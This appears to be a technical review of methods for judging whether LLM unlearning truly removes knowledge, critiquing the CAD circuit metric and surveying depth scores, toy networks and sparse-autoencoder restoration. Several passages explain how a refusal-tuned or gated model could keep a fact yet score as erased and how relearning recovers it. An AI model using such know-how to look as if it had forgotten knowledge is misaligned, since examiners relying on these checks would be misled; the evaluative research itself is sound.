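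The activations changed a lot, but the attribution scores changed by only 4%. Part of the explanation is that the method's training shifts every forget-set activation by the same vector. EAP-IG uses the difference between two prompts, so a shift common to both cancels out. For the scores to stay the same, though, the gradients would also have to stay nearly the same, even after such a large shift has passed through several nonlinear layers. Sadhu and colleagues do not report the activation differences and the gradients separately.

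LUNAR also scores well on the ratio of AS-C to AS-NC, which is meant to identify MANSU's kind of edit. The MANSU paper recommends this ratio as a sign that an intervention is localised in the circuit. The ratio is 3.0 for MANSU, 3.8 for LUNAR, and 1.6 to 1.9 for the other methods. However, the paper labels AS-C inconsistently, marking a low value as better in one place and a high value as better in another.

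### Numbers that do not fit together

For five of the seven methods, CAD and AS-C are identical to three decimals across two models and four datasets, a total of 40 combinations. Sadhu and colleagues explain that when a method changes the whole model, attribution scores and activations shift together. But an attribution score includes a gradient and an activation shift does not, so even a strong correlation should not produce 40 matches this close. One of the five methods also trains only three layers rather than the whole model.

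The two columns may contain the same quantity for these methods. If that quantity is the activation shift, LUNAR's low CAD sets it apart only because the table compares different quantities. LUNAR's activation shift is 1.187, higher than NPO's 0.849 and more than twice the 0.523 of gradient ascent on all layers. The published numbers alone are not enough to determine whether the columns contain the same quantity.

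Other results differ from one table to another:

- The main table gives SimNPO an MMLU score of 0.295 on Llama biology. An appendix table, which is supposed to repeat the same runs, gives 0.553, with a forget accuracy of 0.243. If the appendix is right, SimNPO forgets far more than MANSU at almost the same MMLU score, and general damage no longer explains its high CAD so easily.
- For MANSU itself, two appendix tables list an MMLU score of 0.573 next to a drop of 0.115 from the original model. The original scored 0.603, so the drop should be 0.030. Taking 0.115 from 0.603 gives 0.488, which would fall neatly between the scores of 0.501 and 0.479 at the neighbouring settings in one of the tables.
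- The paper describes MANSU's final pass in two incompatible ways. In one, the pass enlarges every change that is smaller than a floor of $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$. In the other, it resets such changes to zero. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 30 steps, the optimiser would move a typical weight by about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ at most, far below the floor. The first version would then give nearly every changed weight a change of the same size, and the second would undo most of the training.
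- The setup specifies 100 forget questions, but nobody can score 0.763 on 100 questions. It would fit 229 correct answers out of 300, and the other methods' biology scores fit 300 as well. LUNAR's 0.621 does not, so its score may come from a different set of questions or an average over several runs.

These discrepancies make it hard to rely on small differences in the table, or on the one row that resembles the refusing model, but they don't prove that CAD fails to detect refusal.

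### The missing measurement

Sadhu and colleagues plan to release their code, evaluation scripts and results once the paper is accepted. The underlying EAP-IG code is already public. There seems to be no revised version that includes a refusal-tuned model, and no independent replication of the CAD results. Other researchers have since proposed different internal measures of suppressed knowledge, including Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) in *The Geometry of Ignorance*.

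*C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which shares two authors with the CAD paper, had produced suitable refusing models a few months earlier. It used EAP-IG to find the parts of a model responsible for refusal. For each harmful request, the clean run ended with the opening of a refusal and the corrupted run with the opening of a compliant answer. It then fine-tuned two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the MLP channels that EAP-IG had picked out. Adding the difference between the two copies to the original weights gave a model that refused one category of requests.

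The models include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also in the CAD table. After the edit for crime, it refused 83.6% of the harmful prompts in that category, up from 42.2%, and 2.6% of the harmless ones, up from 1.2%. MMLU went from 63.1 to 64.1 and GSM8K from 84.4 to 83.2. Refusals rose sharply, with little sign of damage to general knowledge. None of the five categories is biology, so a test of CAD would need a new edit that makes the model refuse WMDP's questions.

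The result is uncertain. Kasliwal and colleagues found that the channels behind refusal are concentrated in the early layers and the final one, and the final layer's MLP is also in the biology circuit. The two sets of channels may not overlap inside that MLP, but if they do, training a model to refuse changes weights that CAD counts as part of the knowledge circuit, and CAD could rise even though the model has forgotten nothing.

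A direct test would be to compute CAD on the biology circuit for a refusal-tuned model that scores near 0 when it writes its own replies but close to the original under forced choice. A CAD near 0 would support the claim for that model, and a high one would refute it. The attribution scores would take only 20 minutes of GPU time.

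## What a circuit score can and cannot show

Until somebody measures CAD on a refusing model, simple arithmetic can show how the score ought to behave. Take an invented network with a single path from a stored fact to the answer. It is far simpler than any real model, but anyone can check it by hand. Let $k$ be the strength of the stored fact, $w$ a fixed weight and $g$ a gate in a later layer that lets the signal through. The path adds

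$$m = g \cdot w \cdot k$$

to the logit of the right answer, A. With $k = 1$, $w = 2$ and $g = 1$, it adds 2. If A and a wrong answer B would be level without the fact, $m$ is also the difference between their logits.

Suppose the corrupted prompt does not call up the fact at all. The signal leaving the memory then differs by $k$ between the two prompts, and each unit of that signal changes the output by $gw$. EAP-IG multiplies the two, so the path's attribution score is $m$, apart from its sign, and

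$$\text{CAD} = \frac{|m' - m|}{|m|},$$

where $m'$ is the value after unlearning. The table gives four possible changes. Its last two columns show how far the activations at the memory and at the gate move, relative to their original size.

| Change to the network | $m'$ | CAD | Shift at the memory | Shift at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal logit rises | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The gate closes from 1 to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
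| The gate reverses from 1 to −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Training deletes the fact ($k = 0$) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising only the refusal logit gives a CAD of 0, as Sadhu and colleagues predict. Deleting the fact gives 1, but closing the gate gives 0.9 even though the fact is still stored at full strength. Deleting half of the fact would give only 0.5, so a model that keeps the whole fact behind a closed gate would score higher than one that has lost half of it. Doubling the gate's strength would give 1, the same as deletion.

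A CAD near 0 is therefore good evidence that the pathway remains, unless two changes cancel out, such as a halved $k$ and a doubled $g$. A high CAD shows that something along the path has changed, but not necessarily the stored fact.

The closed gate matters because it resembles the case CAD is supposed to expose. Deeb and Roger's half-frozen model was a real example. Its later layers hid birthdays that relearning brought back. If those layers hid the birthdays by weakening the signal, the model would have a high CAD, and an examiner relying on CAD would wrongly conclude that the model no longer knew the birthdays.

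The reversed gate corresponds to a model that has learned to avoid the right answer. Sadhu and colleagues interpret values above 1 as "sign-flipped redirection" and count this as a structural change, but the one-path network still contains the fact at full strength.

The scores may also lose their sign, because the procedure averages absolute values over the questions. If CAD uses those averages, reversing the gate gives a CAD of $|2-2|/2 = 0$. A CAD above 1, such as MANSU's 1.143 on the biology questions, would then mean that some connections in the circuit contribute more than twice as much after unlearning as before.

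### Whether activation shifts help

The companion measures AS-C and AS-NC can distinguish a closed gate from a deleted fact, but only if the gate lies outside the circuit. In that case the circuit contains only the memory, so AS-C is 0 for a closed gate and 1 for a deleted fact.

If the gate belongs to the circuit, AS-C averages both components. It is 0.45 for the closed gate and 1 for deletion, but deleting half the fact would give 0.5, so a score near 0.45 could mean either a closed gate or partial deletion. This arrangement is realistic because the biology circuit for Llama includes the last three MLPs, where a late gate might well be.

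Sadhu and colleagues require a high CAD, a low AS-NC and an AS-C well below CAD before they call a result structural erasure. With the gate inside the circuit, the closed gate meets all three conditions because CAD is 0.9, AS-C is 0.45 and nothing changes outside the circuit. Deletion fails because CAD and AS-C are both 1. On this network, the criteria therefore count the hidden fact as erased but not the deleted one. MANSU's biology figures (a CAD of 1.143, an AS-C of 0.412 and an AS-NC of 0.138) have the same pattern as the closed gate. Real circuits have many paths, so the similarity justifies only further investigation.

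Reporting the two factors in each score separately could help distinguish a closed gate from a deleted fact. When the gate closes, the signal from the memory still differs by 1 between the prompts, but the output's response to it falls from 2 to 0.2. When training deletes the fact, the difference in the signal falls to 0 and the response stays at 2. Separate reporting still would not distinguish deletion from a gate placed before the memory, because that gate would stop the question from reaching the fact and the difference in the signal would also fall to 0.

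### Logits or probabilities

The CAD of 0 for a raised refusal logit depends on measuring the output in logits. In the earlier four-option example, where only the refusal logit rises, from −5 to 8, A's lead over B measured in probabilities starts at

$$P(A) - P(B) = \frac{e^3 - e^1}{e^3 + e^1 + e^0 + e^0 + e^{-5}} \approx 0.700$$

and ends at

$$P(A) - P(B) = \frac{e^3 - e^1}{e^3 + e^1 + e^0 + e^0 + e^{8}} \approx 0.0058,$$

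about 120 times smaller. If a single path is responsible for A's lead over B, integrated gradients with enough blending steps give that path a score equal to this whole difference. CAD is then $1 - 0.0058/0.700 \approx 0.99$, for a model that has forgotten nothing.

The CAD paper defines its "logit difference" as the probability of the right answer on the clean prompt minus its probability on the corrupted one. If A's logit is 1 when the fact is absent, this difference falls from 0.444 to 0.0058, and CAD is again about 0.99. Taken literally, the formula would give the refusing model one of the highest scores for erasure, as long as it refuses on the test prompts. LUNAR's CAD of about 0.04 suggests that the code may use logits instead, but it could also mean that the LUNAR model seldom refused on multiple-choice prompts.

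Logits are the better choice, but a score based on them can still fall when the model has lost no knowledge. Llama models rescale the last activation vector to a roughly standard length before computing logits. If refusal training added a component at right angles to everything else and doubled the vector's length, rescaling would halve every other contribution, including the difference between A and B. CAD would be 0.5, although the options would keep their order and the fact would be untouched.

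### Small networks with known contents

In a large language model, nobody can inspect $k$ directly to see whether a fact remains. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using networks so small that the researchers know what each one contains.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to compress 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct all 16. Each feature is present 10% of the time. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along one axis, so that erasing B's direction would erase A's too. They then froze the encoder, which does the compressing, and trained the rest of the network to keep B's output small. As they acknowledge, freezing the encoder guarantees that B's representation survives, so the experiment tests only whether the network can still use it.

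For a feature of size $t$ and an output $y$, B's part of the training loss is

$$\frac{(y-t)^2}{16} + y^2,$$

which is smallest at $y = t/17$. The best solution therefore shrinks B's output to a seventeenth without losing any information about B. To measure that information, the team used AUROC, the probability that an input containing B produces a larger output than one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Dividing the output by 17 left AUROC at 0.853. Samanta and colleagues did not compute CAD, but on this path it would be 16/17, or about 0.94.

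In practice, training overshot this solution and pushed B's signal below zero, where the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0. Mean AUROC over 100 networks was 0.505. Restoring one number, the constant that the network adds to B's signal before applying ReLU, partly recovered the network's ability to detect B and raised AUROC to 0.815. With a threshold set to give about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

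These networks are an example of the closed gate. Where ReLU outputs a constant 0, its gradient is also 0, so an attribution score for B's output would be 0 and CAD would be 1, even though the frozen encoder still represents B exactly as it did before. The score would not be 0 if a researcher measured the signal just before ReLU, so here too the result depends on the choice of output.

The team also tried replacing B's signal with its absolute value. This raised the output, but AUROC fell to 0.159 because the network now reacted more strongly to A than to B. More output from a silent model therefore does not prove recovery.

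The results changed when the encoder was trained as well. The length of B's vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the constant no longer helped (AUROC 0.501). A linear classifier that looked for B in the four compressed numbers did hardly better than guessing, at 0.511, but a more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before. The remaining trace was fragile, and adding a little noise to the four numbers brought the flexible classifier down to 0.502. Because B's path had lost about 99% of its strength, an attribution score would probably have collapsed even though some information about B remained.

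Most of this weakening came from training the *other* outputs. Starting from the networks with suppressed outputs, the team unfroze the encoder and trained only the 15 features that the network was supposed to keep. B's vector shrank to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B removed from the inputs, the vector kept its full length, and training on B's output alone shrank it only to 0.176. The explanation is that B's signal interferes with the reconstruction of the others. Let $v$ be B's vector, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance of B, and $H$ a matrix that describes how strongly the other outputs respond to $v$. Their loss is

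$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{16}\, v^{\mathsf T} H v.$$

The last term is never negative, so training reduces $v$ in every direction that affects the other outputs. The result assumes that B is statistically independent of the other features and that the rest of the network stays fixed.

Refusal fine-tuning also trains on a retain set, so it might weaken a hidden fact in a similar way. But facts in a language model are seldom independent of what the model is supposed to keep, and Samanta and colleagues say their study does not establish that the same dynamics occur in language models. Their recovery method also needs a saved copy of the earlier constant, which an attacker would not normally have. The method worked less well in networks that had learned their own encoder, where AUROC rose only from 0.540 to 0.658, and hardly at all in networks with an extra trainable layer.

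In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical formulas. A formula might be true when inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or when inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on. Each group of inputs, called a clause, represents a piece of knowledge and is visible in the first layer's weights.

The team used three methods to make networks forget one clause: gradient ascent, a *task vector* and *distillation*. For the task vector, they trained a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. For distillation, they trained a new network to imitate the old one, using only examples that leave out the target clause. They tuned each method until the network never recognised the target clause but still recognised the others.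 Then they compared the weights with the originals and trained the networks further.

| Method | Cosine distance from the original weights | Median epochs to recover when trained on the target clause | Runs that recovered when trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

A cosine distance of 0 means that the weights for the clause point in the same direction as before, and 1 means that the two directions are unrelated. A network recovers the forgotten clause if it recognises at least 80% of the clause's examples within 60 epochs (passes through the training data). Gradient ascent and the task vector left the clause's weights almost unchanged, yet the networks scored zero on the clause. Many of them recovered it without seeing any examples of it.

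Kodama and colleagues then compared the direction in which the weights changed during recovery with the direction back to the original network. In networks unlearned with a task vector, nearly all of the movement in the clause's weights was in the direction of the original network. This was also true, somewhat less consistently, of networks unlearned with gradient ascent. Random drift would not produce this pattern, so further training seems to reverse the unlearning.

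As with CAD, a small distance here is easier to interpret than a large one. The distilled network started from random weights, so its neurons would be arranged differently even if it had learned the target clause. Its failure to recover that clause when trained on the others is better evidence that it lacks the target clause than its distance of 1.013. Cosine distance also ignores length, so it would be 0 even if unlearning had shrunk all of a clause's weights to a tenth of their size. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and neither study trained a network to refuse.

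### Do circuits locate knowledge?

The case for CAD assumes that the circuit stores the knowledge, or is at least a part of the model that any real removal has to change. Researchers disagree about this. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for localised unlearning, cites work by Hase and colleagues in which the success of editing and unlearning was not due to targeting the weights that localisation methods had picked out.

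Sadhu and colleagues cite two papers as evidence against localisation, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Hwiyeong Lee and others, 2025) and *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo and others, 2024). They say both papers found that attribution did not reliably identify the weights to change. But the full title of Guo's paper ends with "Robust Knowledge Unlearning and Editing via Mechanistic Localization", which presents localisation as a route to better unlearning, so it is odd to class the paper as simply negative.

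Sadhu and colleagues argue that the earlier papers relied on gradients, whereas EAP-IG uses causal patching, a stronger test of whether a component produces an answer. This overstates the contrast, because EAP-IG's estimates also come from gradients. Sadhu and colleagues also point out that the earlier papers tested open-ended text, while WMDP tests factual recall, where they consider the evidence for localisation strongest. That difference may limit how far the negative results apply, but it also means the reply covers only multiple-choice questions.

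The paper also describes the layers in the biology circuit inconsistently. Three of the top five are the model's last three layers, and one passage presents this as agreeing with earlier research that found facts in later MLPs. But the background section cites the same research as locating facts in the middle MLPs.

A further argument is that EAP-IG agrees with another method. A measure of gradient sensitivity had picked out layers 14 to 16, and all three are among EAP-IG's top ten. Three layers chosen at random from the model's 32 would all be in the top ten only 2.4% of the time. But neighbouring layers probably have similar scores, and both methods use gradients, which makes the agreement less surprising. Only layer 14 is in the top five, and three random layers would include at least one of the top five 41% of the time.

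### The random-circuit control

The main experimental reply is a control in which Sadhu and colleagues ran MANSU on five random MLP layers instead of the five EAP-IG selected. They also ran it on the layers with the lowest attribution. The original model scores 0.763 on the forget set and 0.603 on MMLU.

| Layers that MANSU trains | Forget accuracy | MMLU | CAD | AS-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution | 0.430 | 0.573 | 1.143 | 0.138 |
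| Random | 0.500 | 0.470 | 0.743 | 0.394 |
| Lowest attribution | 0.551 | 0.451 | 0.511 | 0.481 |

The EAP-IG circuit gives the lowest forget accuracy, the highest MMLU score and the highest CAD. Its CAD is also higher than that of random layers on the other two WMDP subjects, at 1.097 against 0.711 in chemistry and 1.118 against 0.729 in cybersecurity. Sadhu and colleagues call this a direct rebuttal of the negative results.

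The table supports a weaker conclusion, that the choice of layers affects how well MANSU works. Training random layers still achieved 79% of the fall in forget accuracy, and training the lowest-ranked layers achieved 64%. MANSU's advantage on MMLU is uncertain. If its score is really 0.488, as two appendix tables imply, it beats the random layers by only about seven questions out of 400. The paper says the two circuits were compared at matched levels of forgetting, but their forget accuracies differ by seven points.

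The paper draws only one random circuit and does not list its layers. Five layers drawn at random from 32 have a 60% chance of including at least one of EAP-IG's top five, so the "random" circuit may contain part of the real one. Several draws would have shown how much CAD varies with the choice of layers.

Even if the difference in CAD is reliable, it is weak evidence about where the knowledge is stored. CAD measures change in the circuit's scores, and MANSU changes whichever layers it trains. Training the circuit's own layers should therefore raise CAD more than training other layers, whether or not the circuit stores the knowledge. The rise in AS-NC can be explained just as simply, since training layers outside the circuit shifts activations there.

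*LACUNA* describes a related circularity. If researchers use an attribution method to decide where knowledge is stored, and then test another method against that answer, they learn only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* instead chooses the individual weights that will store the knowledge before training the model on the data. A model built this way could provide a fairer test of CAD, because an examiner would know which weights should change.

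The control also raises a problem for Sadhu and colleagues' claim that a method cannot make CAD large without changing the circuit's weights. Training the layers with the lowest attribution gave a CAD of 0.511, about as high as the 0.523 from gradient ascent on the whole model. If they measured both on the original circuit, as their definition requires, then editing layers outside the circuit can change its scores substantially. If they measured CAD on the layers they had trained, the three values in the table describe different circuits, and comparing them is not very informative.

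### How stable the scores are

CAD also needs attribution scores that would stay about the same if researchers repeated the measurement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that EAP-IG selects significantly different circuits when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same source. The paper measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. For example, two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges have an index of 60/140, or about 0.43.

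The paper tested four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on three simple tasks, including subject-verb agreement. CEAP, its alternative to EAP-IG, produced circuits that were at least as stable and about as faithful. Different prompt templates also activated distinct circuits, so an unlearning method might produce a high CAD on multiple-choice prompts but leave a separate circuit for open-ended questions untouched.

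A better approximation may not remove all of this variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores vary from one input to the next even when researchers compute the causal effects exactly. It tested this only on GPT-2 small and two tasks, because exact computation takes a lot of compute. The paper also notes that its stability measures give every edge equal weight, so a circuit might have a stable core even if its other edges change.

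Sadhu and colleagues rank whole MLP layers, which should be more stable than ranking individual edges, and their top five layers held steady. But they report that the sizes of the scores varied between settings, and CAD depends on those sizes.

A useful baseline would be to score the original model twice, on two different samples of questions, and compute CAD between the results. The original model's CAD of 0 in the published table can't serve as this baseline, because comparing scores with themselves always gives 0. If two samples gave a CAD of 0.3 with no unlearning at all, the value of 0.321 for gradient ascent on three layers would mean little.

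### Predicting which facts resist unlearning

Circuits can carry useful information about unlearning even if they don't locate knowledge precisely. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, use them to predict which TOFU questions a model will find hard to forget. They run a simple unlearning method and search for the questions that it removes most and least easily. From these they build an "easy" and a "hard" reference circuit in the original model. If a new question's circuit has similarity $s_E$ to the easy reference and $s_H$ to the hard one, its Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD) is

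$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

A question with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 would score $0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 0.25$, fairly close to the easy end.

The team used these scores to select new forget sets and applied four unlearning methods to each. Average forgetting, calculated from ROUGE on a scale of 0 to 100, was 57.8 for TOFU's usual forget set, 43.7 for the hard set and 61.1 for the easy one. So the score separates questions by difficulty, though it is much better at finding hard questions than easy ones. The scores were almost uncorrelated with text length (−0.02), and a different unlearning loss gave similar scores (a correlation of 0.76).

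Cheng and colleagues report that easy questions rely more on connections between early layers, and hard questions more on late layers and direct connections to the output. But the two kinds of circuit overlap a great deal. A connection from layer 10 to the output, which the paper lists as "unique" to hard circuits, appears in 45.3% of hard circuits and 37.3% of easy ones.

The score also depends on unlearning more than the paper's term "pre-unlearning" suggests, because the researchers have to run unlearning to build the references. They can then score other questions without unlearning them. Finding the references took about an hour for a tenth of TOFU, and Cheng and colleagues recommend the method for offline analysis.

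The CUD paper rules out the possibility that CUD merely reflects vocabulary, because the most common words in the easy and hard sets belong to no single topic. But the most common word pairs are mostly names of TOFU's invented authors. In the hard set, "Ji Yeon" and "Kalkidan Abera" each occur 20 times, and TOFU has 20 questions per author. The hard set may therefore contain many questions about the same few authors, and CUD may partly reflect which author a question is about.

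## Other measurements inside the model

Nobody has published a CAD score for a refusal-tuned model, but researchers have applied another internal measure, the *Unlearning Depth Score* (UDS), to 36 such models. Lee, Kim and Jo introduced UDS in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* in May 2026, the same month as CAD. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original one and check how well the original can still produce the answer.

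### Patching in two stages

The score requires the original model (trained on all of TOFU), the retrained reference and the unlearned model. The team used GPT-5.2 to split each forget-set answer into a lead-in and a fact. In one answer, the lead-in ends with "writes in the genre of" and the fact is "historical fiction". The researchers give a model the question, lead-in and fact together, without having it generate a reply, and record the log-probability of each token of the fact given the true text before it.

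For each fact, they then proceed as follows:

1. They run the original model and record the log-probabilities.
2. They run the retrained reference on the same text and copy its activations at one layer into the original model, at the positions where the model predicts the fact. The original model's remaining layers finish the computation. The fall in log-probability shows how much damage ignorance does at that layer. They repeat this for every layer.
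3. They discard layers where the fall is 0.05 or less.
4. They repeat the patching with activations from the unlearned model.

Let the fact have $T$ tokens, let $s_t$ be the original log-probability of token $t$, and let $s_t^{(l)}$ be its value after patching layer $l$. The fall at that layer is

$$\Delta_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(s_t - s_t^{(l)}\big).$$

With $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ for the retrained reference and $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$ for the unlearned model, the score for one fact is

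$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l / \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l,\, 0,\, 1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l},$$

where "clip" raises negative ratios to 0 and lowers ratios above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means that the unlearned model's activations serve the original model as well as its own. A score of 1 means that they do as much damage as activations from a model that never saw the fact. The model's overall score is the average over all facts.

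The next table shows every second layer for the "historical fiction" example. The unlearned model here was trained with DPO, using a refusal as the preferred reply.

| Layer | Fall with the reference's activations | Fall with the refusing model's activations | Ratio after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
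| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

At layer 15, the last, the reference's activations cut the typical token's probability to $e^{-1.713}$, or 18% of its original value. The refusing model's activations cut it only to 65%. For these five layers the score is

$$\frac{0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436}{0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713} = \frac{0.862}{4.249} \approx 0.20,$$

close to the 0.209 that Lee and colleagues report for all the layers. By this measure, about four-fifths of what the original model knew about this fact is still usable.

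Activations from a separately trained model might fit badly into the original for reasons unrelated to knowledge, which would inflate $\Delta^{\text{ref}}$. Lee and colleagues ran a relevant check by scoring models trained without a tenth or a half of the forget set. In the smallest Llama model, the scores were 0.153 and 0.496, not far from the 0.1 and 0.5 expected from missing knowledge alone.

### Depth scores for refusing models

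The 150 unlearned models in the study, all versions of Llama-3.2-1B, include 18 trained with refusal fine-tuning (IdkNLL) and 18 trained with the DPO version (IdkDPO). The IdkNLL models have depth scores between 0.039 and 0.253, so most of the knowledge is still available in their activations. This result supports the claim that an internal measure can detect knowledge that a refusing model still has, and it comes from the closest published test of that claim.

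The paper does not report forget accuracy for individual models, so it never shows a model with both a near-perfect forgetting score and a low depth score. It also reports attacks that use a model's output probabilities to tell whether it trained on a given text. All 18 models score about 0 on these attacks after comparison with the retrained reference, which is the worst possible result. An examiner who used the attacks would have rejected the refusing models without examining their internals.

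The DPO version is quite different, with a depth score of 0.686 for the configuration that best balances forgetting, privacy and usefulness. This may be because DPO trains the model to make the true answer less likely, while plain refusal fine-tuning doesn't use the true answer. A result for one version of refusal training may therefore not hold for the other.

A score of 0.686 could still reflect a good deal of hiding. The formula gives more weight to layers where ignorance does more damage, and in the worked example those are the late ones. Suppose a model left layers 7 to 11 untouched but blocked the fact completely at layers 13 and 15. Over the five layers in the table, its score would be

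$$\frac{1.299 + 1.713}{4.249} \approx 0.71,$$

although the fact is intact halfway through the network. The profile by layer would reveal this, but the average does not.

Lee and colleagues also broke down the scores of one plain refusal model by type of question:

| Type of fact | Number | Average depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or title | 88 | 0.038 |
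| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

They explain the first row by saying that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes-or-no answer, and so changes deeper layers, but is unrelated in meaning to a name or a title.

The way they prepared the text offers a simpler explanation. A name or a title follows a lead-in, so the model predicts it after the point where a refusal would begin. "Yes" has no lead-in, so the model predicts it where it has learned to start refusing. The copied activations then carry the refusal into the original model and lower the probability of "Yes", whether or not the model has lost the fact. If this is right, 0.624 partly measures refusal. The 21 yes-or-no questions account for nearly half of the model's overall score of 0.076, so the effect on that score is large.

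### Comparing 20 metrics

To check whether depth scores are more reliable than other measures, Lee and colleagues adapted two tests from *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods and metrics. *Faithfulness* uses 30 models trained on data that includes the forget set and 30 trained without it. A metric's score is its AUROC for telling the two groups apart. UDS scored 0.971, so it correctly ordered about 874 of the 900 possible pairs of one model from each group.

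*Robustness* measures stability when researchers round a model to 4 bits or train it for one pass on the forget set. After the extra training, they compare the metric's change in the unlearned model, $\Delta_u$, with its change in the retrained reference, $\Delta_r$:

$$R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_u - \Delta_r|}{|\Delta_u| + |\Delta_r|}.$$

If word overlap rises by 0.5 in the unlearned model and by 0.1 in the reference, $R$ is about 0.33. A low value suggests that the metric missed knowledge that brief training then exposed. Robustness is the harmonic mean of the two stability scores, and UDS has the highest of the 20 metrics, at 0.932. The table includes some of the others.

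| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under rounding | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| ROUGE after the opening "Sure, here is the answer:" | 0.757 | 0.971 | 0.183 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Similarity of activation geometry (CKA) | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

The truth ratio, which only needs output probabilities, comes close to UDS on faithfulness, while ROUGE does badly on both faithfulness and relearning.

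Neither headline figure measures how UDS performs on refusing models, though. The 60 models in the faithfulness test differ in whether their training data included the forget set, so that test doesn't measure whether a metric can tell removal from suppression. The robustness test starts with the 150 unlearned models but excludes any that lost more than 20% of their usefulness or that the metric classifies as still having the knowledge. Each metric's robustness is therefore calculated from a different selection of models. All 18 plain refusal models score far below the UDS cutoff of 0.77, so they are excluded from its robustness score of 0.932.

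Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could use a UDS score in place of repeated tests after rounding and relearning, because the score is so stable. But the score could stay stable after relearning even if the model starts giving the answers again. Metrics may also rank differently in other comparisons. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compared 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model for images and text, and ranked BLEU, another measure of word overlap, first.

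The method may still be able to rank models on benchmarks such as WMDP, which have no retrained reference. When Lee and colleagues skipped the first stage and averaged the damage from the unlearned model's activations, the 150 models came out in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994). Without the reference, though, there is no fixed score that represents real ignorance. The calculation takes about 19 seconds per model at this size and about three minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

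### Reading activations and testing them

The *logit lens*, ranked third for faithfulness above, is an observational method. It applies the model's final step directly to the activations at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting token probabilities show which answer the model seems to be heading towards.

On the "historical fiction" example, the logit lens gives an erasure score of 0.801, while UDS gives 0.209. At layers 7 to 13, the logit lens detects no more of the fact than it does in the retrained reference. But when Lee and colleagues put the same activations into the original model, the later layers still produced the right answer. They conclude that unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that the fixed final step could not read. The two methods agree exactly at layer 15, because no layers remain after it to change the result.

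An example chosen to illustrate a difference usually overstates it. Across the 60 models in the faithfulness test, the gap was much smaller, with the logit lens scoring 0.927 against 0.971. The example does show that a fact can be present in a form that a simple reading misses.

### Restoring features with sparse autoencoders

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, patched information in the opposite direction, from the original model into the unlearned one. They used vision transformers that sort images into classes, and aimed to make them forget birds in the CIFAR-10 dataset and gas pumps in the ImageNette dataset.

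Their tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, called features, and rebuilds the vector from that list. During training, only a few features can be non-zero at a time (16 or 32 in this study). The network therefore cannot spread every concept over all the features, so individual features tend to have a recognisable meaning.

The team scored each feature by how reliably it was active on images of the chosen class and inactive on others. They kept the best 20 for birds and the best 40 for gas pumps. Switching off the 20 bird features in the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points, depending on the layer, but changed accuracy on the other classes by less than a quarter of a point. So the classifier relies mostly on these features to recognise birds.

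For each image, the researchers then computed the features in both models and changed the selected ones in the unlearned model to

$$\hat h_j = h^{\text{unl}}_j + \alpha\big(h^{\text{orig}}_j - h^{\text{unl}}_j\big).$$

Jang and colleagues rebuild the activation vector, then have the unlearned model's later layers classify the image. They count the unlearning as suppression if accuracy on the forgotten class rises and as deletion if it stays low. The table gives the highest accuracy over three layers for six of the 12 methods.

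| Method | Birds before (%) | Birds restored (%) | Gas pumps before (%) | Gas pumps restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
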